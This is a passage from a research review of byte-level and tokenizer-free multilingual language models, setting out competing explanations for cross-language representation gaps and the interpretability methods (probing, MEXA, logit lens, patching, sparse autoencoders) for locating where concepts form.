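Pagnoni and colleagues, who built BLT, object that a tokenizer biases how text is compressed and that one result is inequity between languages. A tokenizer groups bytes by how often they occur together, which only imperfectly reflects how hard they are to predict, yet the model spends the same amount of computation on every token. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of "Mozart" is hard to predict and the rest is easy, so a large network helps with the "M" but is mostly wasted on "ozart". In a language that the tokenizer splits into many short tokens, the model would run many such easy steps. BLT's entropy rule is meant to avoid them.

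A larger vocabulary could hold more words from more languages, but it also needs a larger embedding table. Pagnoni and colleagues point out that Llama 3 needed an embedding table four times the size of Llama 2's to raise the average token length from 3.7 bytes to only 4.4.

Hwang and colleagues, who built H-Net, have a broader objection. They regard tokenization as a handcrafted step in a system that should learn everything from raw data, and they say it degrades performance on complex languages. One of their examples is Chinese, which has no spaces between words and so has to be treated as a special case in a vocabulary or boundary rule. H-Net learns its chunks together with the rest of the network, so Chinese needs no special treatment, and they conclude that the model "can operate naturally on any language". They also consider it an advantage that H-Net can keep to a target number of bytes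 per chunk, whereas a tokenizer's average varies widely between English, Chinese and computer code.

The German company Aleph Alpha comes closest to a claim about meaning. Its *Introducing TFree-HAT 7B* argues that tokenization often favours English and chops other languages into many tiny parts, which makes sequences longer and "the meaning fuzzier". The company's models have a byte-level encoder and decoder around a main network that processes whole words. The company says such a model adapts smoothly to new languages because bytes are universal. However, it trained the base model on English and German, which both use the Latin alphabet and put spaces between words. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), which describes the design, concedes that splitting at spaces suits alphabetic languages and that Chinese may need a different rule.

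The review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) takes a more moderate position. It treats tokenization as one of the main design choices that widen or narrow performance gaps between languages, and says that tokenizer-free models can reduce these gaps but need longer sequences and more computation.

On this view, removing the vocabulary should bring the depths in different languages closer together. The clearest evidence against this view would be an Arabic lag in ByT5 as large as the one in a subword model trained on the same text. The same lag in H-Net would be weaker evidence, since poorly learned boundaries might explain it.

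### The unevenness moves into the bytes

In *MYTE*, Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues (2024) trace the unequal lengths of UTF-8 codes to the standard's gradual development, which gave one-byte codes to basic Latin letters first and left longer codes for other scripts. They argue that byte-level models therefore split text in many non-Latin-script languages too finely, and that the resulting long sequences make training more expensive and learning less efficient.

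Their remedy, MYTE, assigns byte codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. They assume that sentences with the same content differ less across languages in their number of morphemes than in their number of characters, bytes or tokens. The morphemes come from an automatic analysis of text in each language, so MYTE brings back a fixed list of learned units, although the model still reads them as bytes. MYTE is therefore a reasonable way to reduce unfairness, but the learned list makes it awkward for testing what happens without a vocabulary.

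Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, describe the bias more exactly using an "encoding floor", the number of basic symbols a character needs when no vocabulary entry covers it. Under UTF-8 the floor is the character's length in bytes, so it is three times as high for Devanagari as for basic Latin letters. A frequent word with its own vocabulary entry takes fewer symbols than its floor, while text in poorly covered scripts stays close to the floor. A byte-level model has no such entries, so every character takes exactly as many symbols as its floor. Removing the vocabulary therefore ends the inequality caused by uneven vocabulary coverage, but exposes the inequality in UTF-8 byte lengths that the vocabulary had partly hidden.

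Some of the extra length carries no information about the character. Of the 24 bits in a three-byte code, eight only mark how long the code is and which bytes continue it. The other 16 would fit in two bytes, which is all that UTF-16, another standard encoding, uses for these characters. But UTF-16 also uses two bytes for each English letter, so Kim and Jung apply it only to characters that take three or four bytes in UTF-8.

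The rule that forms patches can add its own bias. In *MAGNET*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024) cite a 43-byte English sentence whose Telugu translation takes 148 bytes. A model that puts six bytes in every patch would divide the English sentence into about seven patches and the Telugu one into about 25. Ahia and colleagues therefore want each script to have its own boundary predictor and target length. Hwang and colleagues argue almost the opposite, treating a constant number of bytes per chunk as a strength. The two groups measure evenness differently, since chunks with equal numbers of bytes contain unequal amounts of content. Equal content seems the better standard for studying shared concepts, because the question is how many units the model must combine to reach the same meaning.

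Even the order of the bytes can matter. In Devanagari, a vowel sign belongs to the written character before it, while a consonant starts a new one. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, points out that the vowel sign for "i" and the letter "ma" begin with the same UTF-8 byte. After the same preceding text, a boundary predictor that looks only one byte ahead must therefore make the same decision for both, however much Hindi it was trained on. If the model instead reads the two UTF-16 bytes of each in reverse order, the first bytes differ. Kim also warns that models converted from subword models, such as Bolmo, learn their boundaries from the old tokenizer, so they keep much of its segmentation even though they read bytes.

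A language's byte premium is how many times more UTF-8 bytes it needs than English for the same content. If the encoding is a major cause of delay, concepts in a byte-level model should form in later layers for languages with a high byte premium, even where training text is plentiful, and a shorter encoding should make them form in earlier ones. The view would be less plausible if depth were unrelated to the byte premium, or if re-encoding a language did not change the depth at which its concepts form.

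Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026) ran a related test of prediction quality in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* They agree that researchers overlook the biases of bytes, but they found that the encoding mattered for Chinese and Korean and hardly at all for Tamil and Georgian. They attribute the difference to individual Chinese and Korean characters carrying much more information than Tamil and Georgian ones. The simplest version of the encoding argument has trouble explaining this difference, since all four scripts take three bytes per character in UTF-8. The test does not settle whether models share concepts across languages, because each model learned only one language.

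### Script and training data set the limit

Languages may also share few concepts in a model for reasons that no segmentation method can remove. Words in different scripts have no spelling in common, and one language may have far less training text than another. Training a model on one language can improve its performance in another, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Researchers use the term "script barrier" when this transfer is weaker between languages with different scripts.

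Von Rad and colleagues noticed that tokenizers could have distorted earlier studies of this barrier. If a tokenizer splits a language into more pieces, a fixed number of tokens contains less of its text, and the language may seem to help other languages less for that reason alone. When they varied the tokenizer, transfer barely changed and remained weaker across scripts, so they concluded that the barrier is not a tokenizer artifact.

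This conclusion is narrower than the view it supports because it concerns only transfer, and the same experiments showed that the tokenizer does affect how soon translations become aligned. Von Rad and colleagues also caution that they had only two language pairs with a shared script and two without, so they could not separate the effect of script from that of other differences between the languages. All five languages have plenty of text, so the experiments provide little evidence about languages with scarce data.

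*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) makes a different argument, based on units inside subword models that respond mainly to one language. When the same Hindi sentences were written in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, they activated a largely separate set of units, which matched neither the units for Devanagari nor those for English. Units that represented Hindi itself should have responded to both scripts. Verma and colleagues expected some separation in the early layers, where the tokens differ, but they argue that tokenization alone does not explain why it persists in deeper layers.

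That inference is not entirely secure, because romanizing a sentence changes its tokens as well as its script, and a difference that starts with the tokens could persist through the network. Verma and colleagues also selected units that are specific to a language, which are the least likely to represent a shared concept. They accept that language-neutral components can exist alongside these units. Repeating the experiment on a byte-level model would show whether the separation requires a subword vocabulary, although romanization would still change the bytes.

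*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a shared script as the main predictor of whether knowledge passes from one language to another, and identifies shared tokens as the mechanism. French shares many tokens with English, for example, while Russian shares few. If this is right, script and tokenization are partly the same explanation for why knowledge fails to transfer.

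Switching to bytes would not automatically give languages with different scripts useful units to share. All languages use the same 256 byte values, but the Latin letters of an English word and the Cyrillic letters of its Russian translation have no byte in common. Where different scripts do share bytes, the overlap is often meaningless. The Russian letter в and the Hindi letter ल end in the same byte only because of their positions in Unicode's numbering. A model has to learn to ignore such matches.

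A simpler explanation is the training data. Ahia and colleagues note that earlier work attributed most differences in performance between languages to unequal amounts of text. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* cites an observational study which found that the frequency of knowledge in a language mattered most and transfer from other languages came second. Switching the same texts from tokens to bytes changes neither the amount of text in each language nor how often knowledge appears in it.

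On this view, translations that share a script should still align earlier than translations that do not, even in a byte-level model, and languages with little text should still lag. It would count against this view if a byte-level model trained on the same text largely closed the gap between same-script and cross-script pairs.

### Longer sequences are useful computation

ByT5 spends more computation than mT5 on the same text. When Xue and colleagues introduced ByT5, they said this could be seen as an advantage, whereas in the arguments about encoding, additional bytes are a burden. ByT5 runs its decoder once for each byte it writes, so it needs two to nine times as many runs as mT5, depending on the language.

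They apply this idea directly to non-Latin scripts. One of their comparison models reads whole characters from a list of 47,198, and it did slightly worse than ByT5. They suspect this is because the character model reserves parameters for rare characters, and because ByT5 spends more computation on non-Latin text, which UTF-8 encodes as longer sequences. If the second reason is right, the unequal code lengths that Limisiewicz and colleagues want to remove would slightly help the languages with longer codes.

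In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that longer sequences let a model do more computation without more parameters. A subword model predicts a whole token in one step, while a byte-level model can use a separate step for the byte that is hard to guess. Pagnoni and colleagues also want more computation at hard points, but use patches to direct it there. Wang and colleagues keep every byte in every layer and argue that an ordinary transformer can learn word-like units without a separate stage for grouping bytes.

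In these experiments, byte-level models did better than subword models of equal size but worse than subword models given equal computation. Running a subword model's layers repeatedly closed most of the gap at equal size. The benefit of bytes therefore seems to come largely from the extra computation they require, which can also be added in other ways.

The twelve bytes of पानी give a model twelve positions, and so twelve vectors to work with in each layer, but they do not add layers. If combining the bytes takes four layers, the extra positions do not make up for those four. The argument therefore supports the claim that fragmentation can be harmless in the end better than the claim that concepts form early.

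If we extend Wang and colleagues' argument to languages, it predicts that a model without patches should not perform worse in a language merely because that language's words have more bytes. Concepts might form late in that language, but this should not hurt performance. It would count against this view if such models consistently performed worse in languages with a high byte premium, with the amount of text and the structure of words held constant.

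### Which views can be true together

The vocabulary and the encoding can both cause problems. Limisiewicz et al. and Ahia et al. also criticise subword tokenizers. Their main disagreement with H-Net's developers is that they think much of the problem remains when a model reads UTF-8 and learns a single boundary rule. The vocabulary and a script barrier can also both matter if they affect different things. The tokenizer could determine how early translations align, while script and data determine how much one language helps another, which is roughly what von Rad et al. found.

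The effects of script and encoding are hard to separate because the script largely determines the number of bytes per character. If concepts in Hindi appeared only in late layers, either could be the cause. One way to separate them is to give a model the same Devanagari text in UTF-8 and in a shorter code. If the concepts appeared in earlier layers with the shorter code, the length of the code would have an effect separate from that of the script.

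The views conflict most sharply over whether extra bytes help or hurt, and part of the conflict comes from what researchers hold constant. A language with long codes gets less text if the number of training positions is fixed, but more computation if the amount of text is fixed. Jang and colleagues point out that a comparison of models with different input units cannot match both, and they chose to match the text. Limisiewicz and colleagues could therefore be right that long sequences hurt when positions are fixed, and Xue and colleagues that they help when text is fixed.

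### The points in dispute

Four questions divide the views. Apart from the finding on transfer, the answers here are what each position implies:

| Question | Vocabulary is the cause | Unevenness moves into the bytes | Script and data set the limit | Longer sequences are useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does building words still take layers? | Some, but similar numbers in all languages | Yes, and more where words have more bytes | No clear prediction | Yes, but this need not do harm |
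| Are byte units even across languages? | Roughly, if the model learns its own units | No, unless the encoding or the boundary rule changes | Perhaps not, but other differences matter more | No, but longer sequences bring more computation |
| Do translations align better than in a subword model? | Yes, and in earlier layers | Mainly with a fairer encoding | Not much across scripts | No clear prediction |
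| Does better alignment improve performance? | It should help | It should help | Von Rad and colleagues found no gain in transfer | Performance can improve without it |

How many layers a model uses to build words depends partly on whether one counts the small encoders in BLT and H-Net. Concepts could appear early in the main network even though the model as a whole still uses several layers to build words.

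An average alignment score over all languages could be misleading. If a byte-level model improved alignment between English and German but not between English and Arabic, the average would rise even though differences in script still limited alignment. The comparison therefore has to separate pairs that share a script from pairs that do not.

Researchers already disagreed about the link between alignment and performance before anyone applied it to byte-level models. Von Rad and colleagues cite Gaschi and colleagues (2023), who found a positive correlation between alignment and transfer, and Hua and colleagues (2024), who found that alignment emerged without transfer. If the second result holds for byte-level models, removing the vocabulary could make concepts form at similar depths in every language without improving performance in the weaker languages.

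## How to locate a concept in a model that has no tokens

To test these views, researchers need to find the layer at which a concept forms in each language. They developed most of the methods for this on subword models, where a common word often occupies one position. In ByT5, "water" occupies five positions and पानी occupies twelve. Researchers must choose which of those vectors to examine, and that choice can itself create a difference between languages.

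### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the vectors of one layer. To find where a model represents plurals, for example, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand labelled words and trains a separate probe on each layer. If the probe for layer 3 classifies new words much better than chance, that layer's vectors contain information about whether a word is plural.

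The probe needs one vector per word, usually the average over the word's positions or the vector at its last position. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) compares the two methods on ByT5 and mT5, using number, tense, case and gender in 17 languages. In ByT5's last layer, probes were right 82.9 per cent of the time with the last byte and 76.4 per cent with the average. The gap in mT5 was about the same.

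The attention in ByT5's encoder runs in both directions, so the design does not favour the last byte. The last byte may have done better because the tests were of grammar, and many of these languages mark number, tense and case at the end of a word. The meaning of "water" has no such link to its last letter, so these results are a weak reason to use the last byte for concepts. Averaging could make the Hindi concept seem to form later than the English one simply because the Hindi word is longer. If a word's meaning is concentrated at one byte, averaging over the Hindi word's twelve bytes dilutes it more than averaging over the five in "water". A careful study would try both the last byte and the average at every layer.

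In models that attend only backwards, the last byte of a word may also be too early to read the concept. At the "d" of "cold", the model has not yet processed the next byte, which would distinguish "cold" from "colder". The space after the word marks its end, so it may be a better place to read, but Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words.

A powerful probe might learn the property instead of finding it in the model. Linear probes reduce this risk because they can only use a direction in the vectors. In Dang and colleagues' tests, linear probes scored about two points lower than small neural networks. But a linear probe trained and tested only on Hindi is weak evidence of sharing, because it could rely on a direction that English does not use. A stricter test is to train the probe on English words, perhaps for liquids and solids, and apply it unchanged to Hindi words. If it works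 from layer 9 onwards, the two languages share a direction from that layer.

### MEXA

MEXA compares whole sentences, so it does not require anyone to choose a property or mark where words end. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, introduced it to estimate how well models trained mostly on English handle other languages. They run the model on $n$ sentences and their translations and compute one vector per sentence at each layer. They then compute the cosine similarity $c_{ij}(\ell)$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The score for layer $\ell$ is

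$$\mathrm{MEXA}(\ell)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big(c_{ii}(\ell)>\max_{j\neq i}\{c_{ij}(\ell),\,c_{ji}(\ell)\}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. These invented similarities for three sentences show how it works:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi 1 | **0.82** | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Hindi 2 | 0.58 | **0.74** | 0.77 |
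| Hindi 3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | **0.80** |

The true translations lie on the diagonal. The first pair counts because its value, 0.82, is the highest in both its row and its column. The third pair counts for the same reason. The second does not count because Hindi 2 is closer to English 3 (0.77) than to its own translation (0.74). The score is therefore 2/3.

Even a similarity of 0.74 is not enough to identify the translation. Kargaran and colleagues found that languages whose true translations had a high average similarity to English also tended to have a high similarity for mismatched sentences, with a correlation above 0.9. Ranking the similarities avoids this problem. Random similarities would still score 0.2 on average with three sentences, but only about 0.005 with a hundred. Kargaran and colleagues used a hundred sentences from FLORES, a set of professionally checked translations.

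By default, the sentence vector is an average that gives later positions more weight, because a left-to-right model has read more of the sentence by then. Position $t$ out of $T$ has the weight $t/(1+2+\dots+T)$. If "cold water" is two tokens, "water" gets 67 per cent of the weight. If it is ten bytes, the five bytes of "water" together get 73 per cent. The emphasis on later text is roughly the same in both cases, but with bytes, words that have more bytes count for more. In a Hindi sentence, for example, a six-letter name in Latin script takes up six positions, while a Hindi word of six characters takes up eighteen. Averaging within each word first would correct this in languages that mark word boundaries.

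Using only the last position is simpler but less robust. On Bible verses, scores from the weighted average correlated with task performance at 0.88, compared with about 0.77 for scores from the last token. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised verses and that the last token's vector therefore mainly encoded the next word.

Names and numbers can also produce a match without shared meaning. An English and a German sentence that both contain "Paris" and "1889" share nine bytes before the first layer runs. A score that rises above its value at the embeddings is therefore better evidence of shared concepts than a high score in an early layer.

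### The logit lens

A language model normally multiplies only its last layer's vector by an output matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each possible next unit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a middle layer:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_\ell).$$

Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. When von Rad and colleagues applied the lens to "The capital of France is:", early layers produced unrelated tokens such as "Human", and later layers produced "Paris".

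In a byte-level model the matrix has about 256 rows, so the lens can only yield a next byte. How much that byte reveals depends on the script:

| Language | "Paris" | Bytes in first character | What the first byte alone reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Paris | 1 | The letter P |
| Russian | Париж | 2 | One of 64 Cyrillic characters |
| Arabic | باريس | 2 | One of 64 positions in the Arabic block |
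| Hindi | पेरिस | 3 | A range that includes Devanagari, Bengali, Tamil and Thai |

A model can predict the first Hindi byte correctly just because the prompt is in Hindi. If researchers looked for the first layer at which the correct byte ranks highest, the model might seem to represent the concept at an earlier layer in Hindi than in English.

One remedy is to decode several bytes. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) estimates the probability of a whole sequence at a middle layer instead of only the next token. For a word with bytes $b_1,\dots,b_m$ after a prompt $q$, this becomes

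$$p_\ell(b_1\dots b_m\mid q)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}p_\ell(b_k\mid q,\,b_1\dots b_{k-1}).$$

The researcher supplies the correct bytes one at a time and applies the lens at each step. A word's probability is the product of its bytes' probabilities. Longer words have more factors, so the probabilities of "Paris" and पेरिस are not directly comparable. A fairer test compares each with a wrong answer in the same language, such as London. The Hindi words for Paris and London begin with the same two bytes, so these bytes cancel out in the ratio of the words' probabilities, and the ratio depends on which city the model predicts.

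This still does not show that any single vector contains the whole word, because the later readings come from positions that have already received part of the answer. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that one does. It probed small arithmetic models at the equals sign, just before they write a three-digit result. Models that wrote the result as one token encoded all three digits there, while those that wrote separate digits encoded only the one they wrote first, the units digit. Words may behave differently, because the units digit can be worked out without the others, but choosing "P" requires some information about which city is meant.

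The lens is also least reliable in early layers, where a delay in assembling words would appear. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) uses only the last ten layers for this reason. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that in more than half the layers of the multilingual model BLOOM, the top result was often the input token. Its tuned lens adds a trained correction for each layer, but in a byte-level model it would still produce only one byte.

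The lens is also unsuitable for ByT5's encoder, because the output matrix belongs to the decoder and was never fitted to the encoder's vectors. In BLT, the output matrix comes after the local decoder. A researcher could send a patch vector from a middle global layer straight to that decoder, but the decoder also receives vectors for the bytes so far and may complete a predictable word without using the patch vector. Repeating the test with an unrelated patch vector would show how much the decoder can predict from the bytes alone.

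### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a vector affects what the model does. A researcher replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another run, lets the model finish and checks whether the output changes. (The "patching" here has nothing to do with patches of bytes.)

Busigin and Pinter studied word assembly by artificially splitting words that exist as single tokens. They measured how close the vector at a split word's last piece came to the vector for the intact word. A byte-level model has no intact version of a word to serve as a reference. In BLT, but not in ByT5, a researcher could create one by changing the entropy threshold so that a word forms one patch in one run and several in another.

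It is also hard to replace the vectors of one word with those of another when the words differ in length. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) treats all the tokens of a name as one location, and the same approach could be applied to all the bytes of a word. But "water" has five bytes and पानी has twelve, so their vectors cannot be matched one to one. If only the last vector is replaced, later positions can still recover the old word from the other eleven. Inserting the average of the five vectors at all twelve positions avoids this, but such a pattern may never have occurred in training. A failed replacement is therefore weak evidence that the languages do not share the concept.

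Patching a vector into another prompt suits byte-level models better, because the model can use as many bytes as it needs to express the vector's content. In a repetition test like that of Kaplan and colleagues, it could spell out "Paris" from one inserted vector. However, the model might need only the spelling to repeat a word. Inserting the vector for a Hindi word and prompting the model to translate it into English would be a better test of meaning, provided the model can translate the word when it is given as ordinary text.

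### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder separates a layer's vector into features, much as the transcoders described earlier do, but it reconstructs the vector itself instead of imitating a feed-forward block. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it computes features $f$ from a vector $x$ and then an approximation $\hat x$:

$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{enc}\,x+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat x=W_{dec}\,f(x)+b_{dec}.$$

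Here $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, and training penalises active features as it does in a transcoder.

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) applied this method to two subword models, Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, and found features for number, gender and tense that many languages share. Removing only these multilingual features reduced the accuracy of classifiers for these properties to near chance in every language tested. This is stronger evidence than recording when features are active, because it shows that the classifiers depended on the multilingual features.

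In a byte-level model, counting the positions where a feature is active exaggerates its activity in languages that use more bytes for the same word. Suppose a feature responds to every byte of the word for water, and the sample mentions water 100 times in English and 100 times in Hindi. The feature is active at 500 English positions and 1,200 Hindi positions, so it gets an entropy score of 0.87 instead of 1 and can look specific to Hindi even though it is evenly shared. If the sample had 240 English mentions and 100 Hindi ones, both counts would be 1,200, and the score of 1 would make a mostly English feature look evenly shared.

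Counting sequences, as Harrasse and colleagues did, avoids this, because a word split into many pieces counts only once per sequence. But their sequences were 16 tokens long, and using 16 bytes instead could bias the count in the opposite direction. "Cold water" fits into 16 bytes, while the Hindi equivalent, ठंडा पानी, needs 25, so each Hindi sequence would contain fewer words and give the feature fewer chances to respond. Translated sentences are a better unit because they hold the content constant. Harrasse and colleagues' weighting by activity would also need to change, since in a byte-level model it would favour a feature that responds to every byte of a word over one that responds only at its end.

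High multilingual scores in the first layers would also mean something different, because those layers would have features for single bytes instead of single tokens. A feature for the byte that begins every Devanagari character would also respond to Bengali and Thai, and one for the letter "e" would respond to English, French and German. Both would score as multilingual without representing any shared meaning. To count as a shared concept, a feature should respond to translations of a word but not to unrelated words with similar bytes.

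A search in December 2026 found no study that applied sparse autoencoders, transcoders or the logit lens to a multilingual model that reads bytes or patches. The closest work is the probing of ByT5 for grammar and *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, which examines BLT's patch boundaries in arithmetic. Claims about shared concept features in byte-level models are therefore inferences from subword models or from other kinds of measurement.

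### Comparing depth between models

Once a concept has been found in two models, researchers can express its depth as a number of layers, a share of all layers or the computation spent so far. Take a hypothetical subword model with 32 layers and tokens of 4.4 bytes on average. Its counterpart is a BLT with three local encoder layers, 32 global layers, six decoder layers and patches of eight bytes. (In some of their experiments with patches of this size, Pagnoni and colleagues used three encoder layers instead of one.) Suppose each main layer has 200 million parameters and each encoder layer 20 million. A concept becomes readable at layer 8 of the subword model and global layer 7 of BLT:

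| Measure | Subword model | BLT | Where the concept appears earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of the main network | 8 | 7 | BLT |
| All layers from the input | 8 | 10 | Subword model |
| Share of all layers | 25% | 24% | BLT, narrowly |
| Operations per byte so far | 730 million | 470 million | BLT |

The operation count is twice the number of parameters used, divided by the bytes per position, excluding attention between positions. BLT has a lower count because its global layers run less often.

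The first two rows differ only in whether they include the local encoder. A measure of delay should count the encoder layers, and any concept already readable inside them, because an encoder can combine bytes into words. Hwang and colleagues compare H-Net's outer stages to the tokenizer, embedding table and output layer of a subword model, which would be a reason to leave the encoder out, but a tokenizer and an embedding table only look units up.

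No row includes BLT's n-gram tables, although they can supply a vector for a short word before the first layer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) trained versions of BLT without these tables, with average patch sizes of one to twelve bytes. Such models would suit the test better, provided their training text covered enough languages.

The share of all layers is a poor measure of delay because it depends on how many layers come after the concept has formed. Adding decoder layers to BLT would make the concept look earlier even though it formed at the same layer. Busigin and Pinter's results also support counting layers. In their twelve subword models, the number of layers needed to assemble a word depended on how the model encodes positions, and total depth did not explain it. Models that encode relative positions needed one to five layers, and those with a learned vector for each absolute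 position needed five to ten. A byte-level model and its subword counterpart should therefore use the same position encoding. Computation is a more relevant measure for the argument that longer sequences help.

Comparing the gap between languages across the two models avoids part of the problem. If English and Hindi concepts appear at layers 5 and 8 of the subword model and at layers 9 and 10 of BLT, both appear later in BLT, but the gap shrinks from three layers to one. The three encoder layers add the same amount to both languages, so they do not affect the gap. The threshold for counting a concept as "readable" still affects it. Von Rad and colleagues used a MEXA score of 0.90, which a language with little training text may not reach at any layer. For such languages, researchers could use the layer at which each reaches half of its own highest score, and report that highest score separately.

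## Whether byte models still use layers to build words

A byte-level model has no token vocabulary, but it may still use some of its layers to combine letters into words. If so, languages could still differ in how many layers their words take.

### The cost in subword models

Busigin and Pinter measured how many layers subword models use to build a word from its pieces. They compared pairs of words such as "poor", split into "po" and "or", and "error", split into "err" and "or". Llama2-7B rebuilds "poor" well from its pieces but "error" badly. They then used activation patching to move the vector at the last piece of "poor" into the run on "error", one layer at a time, and checked how close the result came to that of the successful run on "poor". When the replacement closes 80 per cent of the gap between the two runs, the vector at that layer already contains most of what identifies the word.

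These are the layers at which the twelve models reached that point for words in two, three and four pieces. The count starts at zero, so layer 2 is the third layer:

| How the model encodes position | Number of models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (relative), as in Llama | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi (relative), in BLOOM | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| A learned vector for each position, as in GPT-2 | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

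The range of one to five layers for models with relative positions therefore applies to words split into two pieces. In models with rotary encoding, which most current models use, the number of layers needed soon levels off as words get longer. In Llama2-7B, a third piece adds three layers, but going from three pieces to six adds only one more. The pieces in the middle of a word pass information in overlapping windows of two or three layers, so a word with twice as many pieces does not need twice as many layers.

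If bytes behaved in the same way, the seven extra bytes of पानी compared with "water" would add perhaps two or three layers. This extrapolation is rough, because Busigin and Pinter did not go beyond six pieces, and in BLOOM a fourth piece alone added seven layers. They also tested only English words that exist as single tokens in the model's vocabulary. The model had learned "advanced" as a unit before it had to rebuild the word from unfamiliar pieces. It managed this with "ad" and "vanced", but after "advance" and "d" it continued as if the "d" had started a new word, such as "draft" or "diet". A byte-level model gets the same spelling every time and has to combine letters throughout its training, so it may be better at building words than a subword model, which rarely has to.

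Subword models can even handle text split into single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed them text one character at a time and checked whether their internal vectors still encoded the tokens that the tokenizer would normally produce. The best recovery scores ranged from 51.1 to 96.8 out of 100, depending on the model and the dataset. So a network can rebuild word-like units from characters, at least when its training has given it those units as a target, which a byte-level model doesn't have.

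### Signs of words inside English byte-level models

The earliest layer-by-layer evidence from a byte-level model comes from *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (Choe, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2019), in which Google researchers trained an ordinary 40-layer transformer on English sentences. Only about 66,000 of its 836 million parameters were in the table of byte embeddings, so almost all of its information about words had to be in its layers. The researchers gave the model one word at a time, followed by a space, and took the vector at the space. They then compared how similar the vectors were for pairs of words with how similar people rated the words.

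On most of the seven sets of word pairs, agreement with the human ratings rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off or fell slightly. This is consistent with the model spending about a quarter of its depth turning letters into word meanings. The representations were not very good, though. Their best correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, while Swivel, which learns one vector per word, reached 0.40 to 0.76 on the six sets with a published score.

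On two of the sets, one of rare words and the other SimLex-999, agreement instead dipped between layers 4 and 6 and then improved up to the last layer. Choe and colleagues suggest that the model may store words at different depths according to their frequency. This would matter a great deal for a multilingual model, because most words in a language with little training text are rare. But SimLex-999 consists mainly of common words, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. SimLex-999 tests whether two things are alike, not just associated as coffee and cups are, and that finer distinction may take more layers whatever the words' frequency.

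Wang and colleagues looked for signs that a newer model, with 28 layers and about a billion parameters, builds words. They had it copy short phrases such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily" and recorded which original bytes it attended to as it produced each byte of the copy. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position for several consecutive bytes of the copy. The pattern remained when they removed the spaces or replaced them with other separators, so the model was not simply relying on spaces. These positions seem to hold information about a whole stretch of text.

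However, the layers may not build these words entirely on their own. The model's input includes hashed n-gram tables like those in BLT, for sequences of five to eight bytes, and every word in the test phrases has five letters. These tables can therefore supply a vector for the whole word before the first layer runs, as they do for "water" in BLT. Repeating the test without the tables, or with three-letter words, would show how much the layers contribute by themselves.

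Attention does not show whether the gathered information is enough for the rest of the computation, so Wang and colleagues tested that separately. They used a smaller byte-level model to divide the text into stretches of about four bytes, with boundaries at bytes that were hard to predict. Without any retraining, the main model then processed only the average vector of each stretch in a chosen range of layers, and afterwards added the result back to the individual bytes. Performance stayed close to normal when they did this in layers 21 to 27. Ranges that started earlier did more damage, and performance visibly recovered only when the range started at about layer 17 or later.

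The model does not necessarily need 17 or 21 layers to build a word. If the information about a word sits mostly at its last byte, averaging mixes it with the vectors of bytes that carry little of that information. The middle layers may also be using individual letters for other purposes. Passing on only the vector at the end of each stretch would better test when the model has finished building a word.

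Wang and colleagues applied the same procedure to a subword model, which did much worse in nearly every range of layers. They conclude that the tolerance for averaging is a property of byte-level models. But four subword positions cover about 18 bytes, or several words, so the procedure merged far more text than it did in the byte-level model. A fair control is hard to design because a group covering the same four or five bytes would contain only about one subword, leaving almost nothing to merge.

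A model trained from the start with far fewer byte-level layers can do almost as well on general benchmarks. In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) compared small 12-layer models. One processed every byte in all twelve layers. Another processed every byte only in the first and last layers, while the ten layers between them worked only at word boundaries, which it identified from the spaces. The all-byte model averaged 41.2 on three general benchmarks, and the other averaged 39.8. On tasks that involve manipulating letters, the all-byte model averaged 62.6 and the other 0.1.

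So a single layer can gather enough of an English word at one position for the later layers to work with, although the model then loses information about the letters. This is consistent with Choe and colleagues' ten layers if gathering the letters takes few layers and working out what they mean takes more. However, the benchmark scores are weak evidence. The models had only about 100 million parameters, and one of the three benchmarks offers two choices per question, so its scores of around 61 per cent are not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

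All of this evidence is from English. Wang and colleagues trained on the ClimbMix dataset and give no results by language, but their test phrases and text benchmarks are in English. Edman and Fraser used the same dataset and say their experiments are limited to English. They warn that Chinese might show different trends because it has shorter words and a larger character set.

### ByT5's deep encoder

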